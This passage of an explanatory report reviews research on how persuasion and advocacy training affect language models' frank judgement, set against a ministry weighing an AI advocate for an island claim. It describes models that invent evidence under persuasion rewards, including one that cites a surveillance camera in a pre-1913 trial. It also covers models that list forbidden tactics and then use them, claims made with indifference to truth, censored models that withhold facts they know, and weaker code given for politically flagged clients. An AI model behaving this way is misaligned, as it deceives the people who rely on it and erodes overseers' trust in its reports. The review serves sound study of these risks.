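Prediction can explain the rest, in line with Bem's self-perception theory and the persona account. Someone who chooses to write a favourable essay about Putin probably likes him more than someone ordered to write one, so a model that continues each conversation plausibly should rate him higher when the essay was chosen. A model's apparent self can also depend on a single line of text. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models that favoured themselves in word-association tests switched to favouring a rival when researchers told them they were the rival.

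GPT-4o may have learned the effect of choice from psychology textbooks. It behaved more as the classic theory predicts than like the students in the replication at 39 laboratories, for whom choice made no detectable difference. This explanation is speculation, and one result counts against it. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to simulate the participants in classic experiments of this type. A simulated participant with no psychological theory built into it did not change its attitude under any condition, so training on text about the effect does not automatically produce it.

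The figure for essays written under orders is more useful to the ministry, because an official would ask for a brief that way. About three-quarters of the gap remained when the essays were ordered. Making the assignment explicit therefore helps a little within a conversation, but much less than it helped the model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code that users had openly requested.

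### Newer models and longer conversations

GPT-4o is now an old model, and searches up to December 2026 found no repeat of the essay experiment on a model released in 2026. But related experiments show that arguments in a conversation shift the judgement of other models, including some newer than GPT-4o.

Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, asked four models about 62 political statements, with and without an argument for or against each one. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2, a model from the French company Mistral averaged −0.28 with no argument, +0.79 with a supporting argument and −0.58 with an opposing one. One exception was Meta's Llama 3.2, which became slightly more favourable when the opposing argument came in the same message as the question.

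Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested stronger models in longer conversations. They had pairs of models from different developers argue opposite sides of moral dilemmas and safety questions, then asked each model for its view again. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Each model also read its opponent's arguments, so these figures don't isolate the effect of its own advocacy. A model that faces a capable opponent may even end up less favourable to the side it argued.

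Reading alone had a smaller effect. After reading long political texts, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers on political questions, and the most affected model, xAI's Grok 4, changed 27.2%. When the models searched the web for their own material, the figures fell to 1.7% and 10.8%. An official who wants a frank view might therefore do better to let the model find its own evidence than to give it a long one-sided document. Keeping the conversation short offers less protection, because the models' stated beliefs shifted within the first few rounds of one-sided persuasion.

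How much a model's judgement shifts also depends on the kind of claim it reads. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) studied how four models handled evidence that conflicted with their answers. The models resisted clearly false claims, but overstated or absolute claims persuaded them, some models much more than others. A competent brief about the island contains few plain falsehoods but many overstatements, such as "the treaty settles the matter beyond doubt".

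A brief also leaves out facts. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), models summarising court cases generally included fewer facts when given the role of an opposing lawyer than when given the role of a judge or no role. The facts they did include in the lawyer role showed only a small measured slant. But if the brief omits the 1887 landing, the conversation contains no mention of it when the official asks the model for an estimate.

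### Debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 three-round debates on six policy motions among ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After writing each speech, a model privately stated the probability that its own side would win. None of the experiments above collected this estimate, which is close to what the ministry's lawyers want to know.

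Two opponents' chances of winning should add up to 100%, so the models' average confidence in winning should be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing their opponent's case. It rose to 83.3% by the end, although each side had by then read the other's arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished at least 75% confident.

A model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate identical copies of themselves.

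| Debate | Average confidence after the first speech | After the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| With an instruction to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

The third row is the most informative because the models started at the correct figure, which the prompt supplied, and moved away from it as they argued. They had no grounds for this, since an identical copy was arguing the other side equally well.

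The instruction in the last row resembles the exercise of listing weaknesses that removed the bias in Babcock and colleagues' human negotiators. Here it stopped most of the rise in confidence, but the models were still about 17 points too confident from the start. The ministry's lawyers should therefore not expect asking for counterarguments to undo the effect of a brief the model has already written.

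The experiment is a limited guide to frank advice for two reasons. Every model was still in the role of debater when it estimated its chances of winning, whereas the lawyers would tell theirs to stop arguing. No model gave an estimate before its first speech, so some of the initial overconfidence may come from being told to compete rather than from writing the argument. For comparison, Prasad and Nguyen cite human college debaters, who put their chances at about 65% on average.

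A model's earlier opinion may also affect how well it argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first measured the views of four models on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked each question five times, then asked it again in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then argued both sides, and a fifth model judged the debates.

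The debating models won more often when they defended the view they had stated beforehand. This could mean that a model keeps its own view when assigned the other side, and argues that side less well as a result. But the judge picked the same answer about 85% of the time, whichever model defended it. If the debaters and the judge tended to share opinions, a debater would win more often on its own side because the judge already agreed.

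Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare individual arguments without telling it who had written them. It rated arguments against a model's stated view as clearer and more relevant than arguments for it. An official therefore cannot tell from a well-written brief whether the model would endorse it if asked directly. The researchers did not ask the debaters for their views again after the debates, so the study does not show whether arguing changed those views.

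When a model could choose which side to argue and was told that the judge disagreed with it, it often argued the judge's view. It rarely argued against its own view when it was given no description of the judge. If officials tell a model what the minister hopes to hear, its advice may lean that way, even if they haven't asked it to argue for one side.

### What a fresh conversation removes

*Carry-over* is a change in a model's answer caused by earlier text in the conversation. Unlike drift, it ends when the official starts a new conversation. The two can occur together, as in this invented example, where the sound estimate of the ministry's chance of winning in court is 60%.

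| Model | Estimate in a fresh conversation | Estimate after writing a brief |
|---|---|---|
| Control, trained on neutral text | 60% | 70% |
| Advocate | 72% | 85% |

The control model shows 10 points of carry-over and no drift. The advocate's estimate is 12 points too high before anyone mentions a brief, and writing one adds another 13. Opening a new conversation lowers the advocate's estimate from 85% to 72%, but only a change to the model itself could lower it to the control's 60%. If a researcher asked the advocate for its frank view straight after a brief and compared the answer with the control's in a fresh conversation, they would overestimate the drift at 25 points, about twice its true size.

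Carry-over is the easier problem to avoid. The official can ask for the estimate before the brief, or ask for each in a separate conversation. Pasting the finished brief into the new conversation for comment would bring the problem back, since Cummins and colleagues found that an essay shifts the ratings no matter who wrote it.

Starting a new conversation also doesn't always remove the influence of earlier ones, because some chatbots have a memory feature that carries details over. Lehr and colleagues switched this feature off for their study, along with the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models. If a ministry's supplier trains the next version of its model on the ministry's own conversations, briefs that once affected only a single session could affect the new model's weights.

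## What rewarding persuasion does to accuracy and to spotting falsehoods

When the ministry's model is rewarded for persuasion, it gets the same reward for a false claim about the island as for a true one that changes foreign readers' views by the same amount. Several groups have measured how such rewards affect the accuracy of a model's arguments, and one has also tested whether the trained model can still recognise a falsehood when asked directly.

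### More claims and more errors

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In the United Kingdom, 76,977 adults took part in its experiments, in which 19 models argued for 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a model that could search the web to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

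Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

One of the training methods used a *reward model*, a second model that scores the first one's replies. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a Llama model with 8 billion weights moved listeners by about 9 points instead of 6.

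This method doesn't change the persuading model's weights, so it cannot cause drift. A ministry could return to its original model by switching off the selection. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which does change the weights. The table shows the effect of each method on two Llama models, along with the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently.

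| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate. This offers the ministry little reassurance, because the training raised persuasiveness by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance, so the result says little about what happens when persuasion training works. The models may also have become more accurate by imitating a more accurate model, since many of the conversations probably came from GPT-4o.

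The most persuasive prompt told the model to focus on facts and evidence. Under that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that accuracy may fall because a model making more claims runs out of reliable facts and starts using weaker material.

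The averages fit this account. In a typical condition, a model made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it made 22.5, and 30% were inaccurate. About 6 of the roughly 17 extra claims were inaccurate, which is about twice the typical rate. The errors themselves did not seem to increase persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

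A press officer who knows ten solid facts about the island but has to supply 25 will make mistakes in the same way, without changing his mind about the claim. The errors in the study are false statements in the advocacy itself, and the study didn't ask the models for their frank views.

### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or news story, and twenty simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message that most readers preferred. They used GPT-4o to check messages from before and after training for problems, such as a sales pitch that contradicted the product's description or a post that inflated the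 death toll in a news story.

| Problem | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139.2% |
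| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% |

The relative changes sound more alarming than the absolute ones. In a second version of the training, which also taught the models to predict readers' comments, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. That is about three more posts in every hundred. The same training cut the share for Llama to 5.53%.

El and Zou describe the harm as part of a trade-off with competitive success, but two of their results fit that description poorly. Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated readers while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful, even though the readers preferred them to the original model's pitches only 50.08% of the time. Some of the harm may therefore come from fine-tuning in general. Training a control model on randomly chosen messages could show whether it does.

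Still, misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons El and Zou made, even though they had told the models to be truthful. This gives the ministry a reason to check the advocate's public statements. But it is weak evidence about the advice the ministry's lawyers would get, because El and Zou, like Hackenburg and colleagues, examined only what the models wrote for an audience.

### A prosecutor at the Old Bailey

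*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the ministry's problem. The researchers built a game from records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. A second, larger model plays a juror, who can't see the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty.

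Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor by reinforcement learning on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 for testing. The reward for each game was:

reward = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀ + 0.1*f*

Here *μ*₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start, *μ*₃ is that probability after the third argument, and *f* is a score for writing in the required format. A prosecutor who moves the juror from 10% to 90% earns 0.8 plus the small format bonus, whether the evidence was real or invented. Other researchers are developing similar rewards. The method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) scores every turn of a conversation by how much the listener's beliefs have changed.

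The training made the prosecutor far more persuasive. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 raised a stubborn juror's probability of guilt, which started at 10%, by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, it raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 37 points to 86.

After training, the prosecutor also invented much more evidence, even though its instructions told it to be honest about what it presented. Its fabricated claims per game against the stubborn juror rose from about one to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and video from a pub's surveillance camera. The collection of trials ends in 1913, before such cameras existed.

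In a separate task, the model that played the juror also counted fabrications. It listed each specific fact, such as a named witness, a document or a date, that did not appear in the evidence. Human reviewers checked the model's judgments on fabrication and ten other kinds of misconduct in 30 games, and agreed with 95% of those judgments.

Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models in two roles outside the training: a seller who wants a buyer to view a house, and a nutritionist who wants a patient to change diet. Both models fabricated substantially more than before the training, and the larger one more than doubled its number of fabrications. A model that learned to invent evidence about the island might therefore also do so in a trade dispute. But the seller and the nutritionist were still trying to persuade someone, so this result doesn't show that the training increases fabrication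 in frank advice.

The game's design probably encouraged invention, because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true and so had no reason to doubt the pub's surveillance camera. In these games, false information was among the tactics most strongly linked to larger changes in the juror's view, though honest tactics such as logical argument also worked. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the British participants were no more persuaded when a model was told to make things up. The ministry should expect more fabrication if it trains its advocate on simulated readers who believe everything than if it trains on people who can look up the treaties.

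### Can the prosecutor recognise its own inventions?

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the prosecutor could identify its own claims as false. For each model, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three *checkpoints*, which are copies saved at the start, halfway through and at the end of training. They showed every set of claims to every checkpoint and asked whether each claim about the case was true.

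They asked in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case background, the evidence list and the claim, with no argument to continue. In the in-role version, it saw the trial up to just before it had made the claim. The judge then interrupted with the same question and required a truthful answer for the court record. The error rate was the share of fabricated claims that the model accepted as true.

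When tested on the same fabricated claims, later checkpoints accepted more of them than earlier ones did. At every stage, the checkpoints made more errors on the in-role question than on the direct one. Claims invented late in training were easier to recognise than those invented early, presumably because they were more blatant. If Wei and colleagues had tested each checkpoint only on its own inventions, they would therefore have missed some of the decline.

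The direct question matters most to the ministry's lawyers. No earlier argument could have influenced the answer, so the extra errors must come from the persuasion training, which changed the model's weights and made its plain answers about evidence worse. The error rate was even higher when the model answered in role, an increase that resembles the carry-over that follows an essay.

### Changed belief, lost skill or a habit of saying "true"

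The decline could have several causes, with different implications for the ministry. The most worrying is that the model's view of what is true has changed. After prosecuting more than a thousand cases, it might have become readier to accept any statement that helps the prosecution. It can't have learned to believe particular pieces of false evidence, because the test cases were not part of its training and it was given a list of the real evidence. A general bias like this would be the kind of drift that concerns the lawyers, because it would also make them overrate the island claim.

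The model may instead have become worse at comparing a statement with a list, because reinforcement learning rewarded it for persuading the juror and never for reading carefully. The lawyers would then get unreliable answers, but the errors would not consistently favour the ministry.

A third possibility is that the models simply became more inclined to answer "true". Every claim in the test was fabricated, so a model that called everything true would have been wrong every time, even if it could still tell real evidence from invented evidence. The models did not call everything true, since they still rejected blatant inventions more often than subtle ones, but a weaker bias toward answering "true" would fit all the results.

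A test with more kinds of statement could distinguish between these explanations. The invented figures below show how often a model might accept each kind as true.

| State of the model | Invented, helps the prosecution | Invented, helps the defence | Real evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Tilted towards the prosecution | 50% | 15% | 90% |
| Worse at checking | 50% | 50% | 75% |
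| More inclined to say "true" | 50% | 50% | 97% |

Wei and colleagues' test corresponds to the first column of figures, where all three explanations predict the same rise. They conclude only that some fabrication is hallucination rather than deliberate deception, meaning that the model doesn't recognise its claim as unsupported.

Some of the test items may also have been ambiguous. The example that Wei and colleagues print comes from the 1804 murder trial of a man who shot someone during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, London. The claim is that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. This could be true even if the evidence doesn't support it, so a model that answers "true" may be making a reasonable guess. The claim arguably shouldn't have been in the test, because the instructions for counting fabrications excluded statements about what no witness saw.

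An earlier experiment suggests that such training may not change what a model believes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small Llama models trained by reinforcement learning to satisfy shoppers. The model received private information about a product and then advised a customer who wanted a particular feature. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information didn't mention the feature, the model made that claim 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards.

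Liang and colleagues also put a separate multiple-choice question to the model about each feature and treated the probability it gave to the answer as its belief. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims to customers. An index near 0 means the claims depend closely on the beliefs, and one near 1 means they hardly do. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The index alone can't show why, because it would also rise if the beliefs became random. But the trained model made many more positive claims even about features it considered unlikely. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

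The lawyers could get a sound answer by asking the ministry's advocate privately if it behaved like this shopping assistant, but they could not rely on its answer if it behaved like the prosecutor. The shopping experiment tests belief better because it included features that were present, absent and unknown. The prosecutor's training is closer to the ministry's because it rewarded changing someone's mind about a disputed question rather than pleasing a customer. Neither experiment had the model make a forecast. Wei and colleagues could have asked their prosecutor how likely a conviction was and compared its answers with the real verdicts in the court's records.

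### Safeguards in the courtroom game

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the prosecutor both persuasive and honest. The simplest was a longer prompt that defined 31 acceptable tactics and 11 forbidden ones, including false information and misquoting the evidence. Before reinforcement learning, this prompt reduced the number of forbidden tactics per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Fine-tuning on honest arguments written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini brought the reductions to 45% and 16%.

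Most of this benefit faded once the reward for persuasion took effect. The trained models sometimes listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their written reasoning and then used them in the argument. The ministry should not assume that an advocacy model will follow its rules just because it can state them.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic the prosecutor used in a game. Leaving aside the format bonus, an argument that moves the juror from 10% to 90% with three forbidden tactics receives a reward of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. An honest argument that moves the juror only from 10% to 50% receives 0.4.

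After 200 steps with this penalty and the longer prompt, the use of forbidden tactics had fallen by more than half in both models. Starting from the honest examples increased the reductions to 72% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger one. However, the prosecutors' persuasiveness improved much less than it did without a penalty. Combining the prompt, examples and penalty gave the best balance between persuasiveness and avoiding forbidden tactics, comparable to that of the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

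The penalty sharply reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to believe, but was less effective against distortions of the evidence. This may be partly because the penalty for using false information is a flat 0.3, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. A ministry could penalize each false claim instead.

Even a penalty for fabrication would not catch an advocate that cites only genuine treaties and never mentions the 1887 landing. In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues found that true but misleading statements harmed customers' decisions nearly twice as much after training as before, and became more harmful than unsupported claims.

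For the last safeguard, Wei and colleagues added exercises to reinforcement learning in which the models judged whether statements about the case were true. The statements included real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and the model's own fabrications. The models became almost perfect at identifying fabricated claims, yet they used forbidden tactics about as often as before. Models trained with the penalty behaved much better but did not become significantly better at spotting fabrications.

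A model's statements as an advocate and its ability to recognise what is true therefore have to be tested separately. If the ministry corrects its advocate's speeches, the advice may still be unreliable. More hopefully, practice at honest checking may protect the advice even while the speeches remain unreliable. The evidence for this is incomplete because the final test again contained only fabrications, so a model that had learned to answer "false" too readily would also have done well. Wei and colleagues did not try inoculation prompting, which means openly requesting the unwanted behaviour during training.

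These results come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the recognition test used only the two smallest. A larger model may be better at remembering which evidence is real, or at inventing evidence that is hard to detect.

### Training the skill without the slant

The ministry might avoid some of these problems if a model can learn to persuade without learning to favour a side. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a model first on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments, and concluded that persuasiveness can be trained and is independent of a model's ideological biases.

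The training setup makes this somewhat plausible. In the conspiracy stage, the system prompt instructed the model to give its opinion and be truthful, which presents the conspiracy theories as the model's own views. In the persuasion stage, the prompt instructed it to make the user's text more persuasive, a writing task that a model can do well for any side without endorsing the text.

But Dalmiere and colleagues measured only their readers' attitudes, so they inferred, rather than tested, that persuasive skill and slant are independent. Their results show only that persuasive skill can increase without further training on conspiracy material.

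Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model also learned from conversations about a politically balanced set of positions, so a model can be taught persuasion without always arguing for the same side. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor never argued for the defence. Training it in both roles might prevent its errors if they come from a bias towards the prosecution, but would not help if it has lost the skill of checking evidence. The ministry could train its model to argue both sides of many territorial disputes and assign it the island claim only in the system prompt. None of these experiments compared the frank answers of a model trained to argue both sides with those of a model trained to argue for only one.

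## What models trained to a state's line say and know

Some widely used models already give the answers a government wants. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and several Chinese developers have trained models to refuse questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or to answer with the official account. Researchers can ask these models plain questions without telling them to argue a case, so the answers are assessments of the kind the ministry's lawyers want.

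### False answers with the facts behind them

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained to a state's line still know the facts they leave out. They worked mainly with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. Another model wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics. The researchers kept the 100 that the larger Qwen model answered least accurately and used 90 of them for the final test. They drew more than 1,500 reference facts from answers by OpenAI's uncensored GPT-4.1 mini and had a third model check them.

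The Qwen models often stated falsehoods. For example, when asked how policy had affected Uyghur traditions in Xinjiang, the larger model replied that the government had always protected and promoted them. But the models sometimes answered such questions correctly, so the information was still in their weights.

Casademunt and colleagues also had the models judge their own answers, presented as if another model had written them. Each model separated truthful from untruthful answers nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. But when asked directly whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased, the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. The ministry's lawyers might therefore do better to show the model its estimate in a new conversation, as someone else's work, than to ask whether it has been honest. However, the test left out answers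 on which the measures of accuracy disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge.

Fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects brought back many of the missing facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model supplied 26% of the reference facts before this training and 73% after it. The examples contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so the extra facts must have come from the model itself. The honesty examples' content was only part of the cause, because training on ordinary chat examples also made the model's answers more truthful. Its answers became less truthful when it was trained on the same chat questions with responses written by DeepSeek, another Chinese model.

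Simply changing how they presented the questions also helped, including with three much larger Chinese models. No method removed every falsehood.

Both sides of the debate about advocate models can use this result. The knowledge survived the training, and fairly simple methods recovered much of it, which supports the view that a model can follow a line without losing its knowledge of the truth. But the Qwen models gave the official account when asked plain questions, even though nobody had told them to speak for the government, so their default assessment was already wrong. That should worry the ministry more, because its lawyers will usually ask once and won't have a list of 1,500 facts to check the answer against.

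Recovery may also be easier for facts than for forecasts. The date of a landing is in the training data, and a better question can bring it out. But the model has to estimate the chance of winning in court from the evidence each time, and nobody has tested whether honesty training would correct a bias in how it weighs that evidence.

### From refusing to giving the official account

A model that fluently gives the official account of 1989 is much closer to an advocate than one that refuses to discuss it. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that Alibaba's smaller models have moved from refusing to giving the official account. The test used 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. A second model scored each answer from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts).

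| Model | Released | Refused | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

Frank also asked matched questions about Western events. The counterpart to Tiananmen was Kent State, the American university where soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. Every model scored about 1 on these questions, which suggests a tilt towards one state rather than general evasiveness. However, the matched questions were in English, so language could account for part of the difference. The scores are also rough, since model judges agreed with people only slightly more than half the time on a related task with eight categories.

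Human reviewers confirmed the broad pattern in 128 answers to questions in Chinese. They found official framing in 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and judged 3% accurate. By contrast, 88% of the answers from GLM-4, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, were accurate, 12% were refusals and none used official framing. A developer subject to the same national rules can therefore release a model that answers mostly accurately and declines to answer the rest. This fits Marks and colleagues' prediction that training a model to decline does less harm than training it to deny, though the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

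A model can also keep repeating the official line after it has stopped refusing questions. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) compared a Qwen model with a version that other developers had altered so that it would not refuse. The original refused 26 of 243 questions and the altered version refused none. The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close equivalent, appeared in 166 of the original's answers and still appeared in 115 of the altered version's. If the ministry checks only whether its advocate answers questions about the island's history, it could miss bias in the answers.

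Frank tried to remove the political bias by blocking the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes sensitive questions from ordinary ones. In three models, including an American one, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. In Qwen3-8B, the same intervention made the answers worse, and 72% of them contained confusions or invented material, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its censorship. But the intervention may simply have damaged the model, since Casademunt and colleagues recovered facts from other Qwen3 models with gentler methods. Under either explanation, an intervention that is harmless in one model could badly damage another.

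### The official line as a premise

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the ministry's lawyers may not be able to catch bias by reading it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 in both Chinese and English on a ten-question test about Taiwan's sovereignty, while DeepSeek's earlier chat model scored 5 in Chinese. R1's reasoning included the statement that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". The test is short, and the right answers to questions about sovereignty are disputed. But if an advocate model treated the ministry's position as a premise in the same way, its reasoning could look careful and still lead to an inflated estimate.

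None of these studies measured calibration. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) came closest, comparing the probability that a model gives to a true sentence with the probability it gives to false alternatives. A model with 8 billion parameters strongly favoured the true sentence that China sent soldiers against civilian protesters in 1989. It favoured a false sentence by a similar margin on whether China now censors discussion of those events. Checking a model trained for advocacy on a few basic facts about the island would therefore not show whether its answers to more pointed questions are reliable.

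### Code for a client in Tibet

Training a model to follow a state's line might also affect work unrelated to politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which the American security company CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1. The system prompt could mention a type of client, such as a bank, and a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

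A model that graded R1's code classified 19% of it as vulnerable to attack when the prompt mentioned no client, and 27.2% when the client ran an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. It would write a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then reply that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app, so no outside filter could have caused these refusals.

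CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that the cause may be emergent misalignment, with political training teaching the model to associate names such as "Uyghurs" with bad things and so to behave badly when they appear. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes it somewhat more plausible. After researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture that included insecure code, the model seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. But the trigger in that experiment resembled the bad training examples, and there is no sign that DeepSeek trained R1 on bad code for Tibetan clients.

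Other explanations do not require political training. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that, in CrowdStrike's tests, code for the militant group Islamic State contained nearly twice as many flaws as usual. Most governments oppose that group, so R1 may write worse code for any client that its training text links with danger. It may also have learned to associate remote regions with simpler software.

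Chance could also account for some of the result. Each combination produced 250 answers. If the baseline did too, the 8.2-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, one or two increases that large could appear by chance. CrowdStrike reports several statistically significant differences, but doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. Chance is less likely to explain all of them, though, because they involved Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs.

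Searches to December 2026 found only one independent replication attempt, posted by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* reported no such effect. This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result, because in one of the new experiments the graders judged 85% of the code vulnerable even without political wording, which left little room for an increase. The team also had no background in security and lacked many details of the original design. CrowdStrike's result is best treated as unconfirmed. The ministry could run a similar check at little cost by having its advocate review the same contract for a client at home, one in the neighbouring state and one elsewhere.

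### The same facts with different weights

Kamińska and Klynina's study of Ukrainian- and Russian-oriented models also includes a rare comparison with a model's starting point, Google's Gemma 3. They asked the models about ten disputed claims, including that Ukraine's Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 were a coup organised by the United States.

When prompted in Russian for a structured analysis, Gemma gave an average of 70% to the reading that the evidence supports and 30% to the Kremlin's. Saiga, the Russian-oriented version, gave the supported reading 78%, and Lapa, the Ukrainian-oriented one, gave it 50.5%. Fine-tuning thus raised the figure by 8 points in Saiga and lowered it by almost 20 in Lapa, with no sign that anyone intended either change.

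The largest gap was on the Kremlin's claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime". Lapa gave the supported reading 30% and Saiga gave it 95%, though both listed much the same facts, such as the poor election results of far-right parties. Saiga described the Kremlin's arguments as propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate objections. The two models would have scored about the same on a quiz on the facts. The ministry's advocate could likewise recall the 1887 landing perfectly and still give it too little weight.

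The percentages were unstable. On whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was much stronger, then gave it only 35%. A shorter, conversational version of the question raised the figure to 75%. On Russia's annexation of Crimea, all four models gave exactly 75% in the structured Russian test. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that the large number of legal documents about Crimea outweighed any effect of fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning would change a model's answers less on famous disputes than on ones few people have written about, such as a quarrel over a small island.

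These figures show how much credit each model gave to two accounts of the past, so they can't be scored against later events as forecasts can. Kamińska and Klynina also couldn't trace the changes to particular training text. They suspect that Saiga learned from Russian writing that rebuts the Kremlin's claims, but they had no direct evidence.

### State media at question time

Li and colleagues found that retrieved state media moved models' answers towards a country's territorial claims. They also measured its effect on accuracy, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Retrieving state media lowered accuracy in eight of 16 combinations of model and source, raised it in two and made no clear difference in six.

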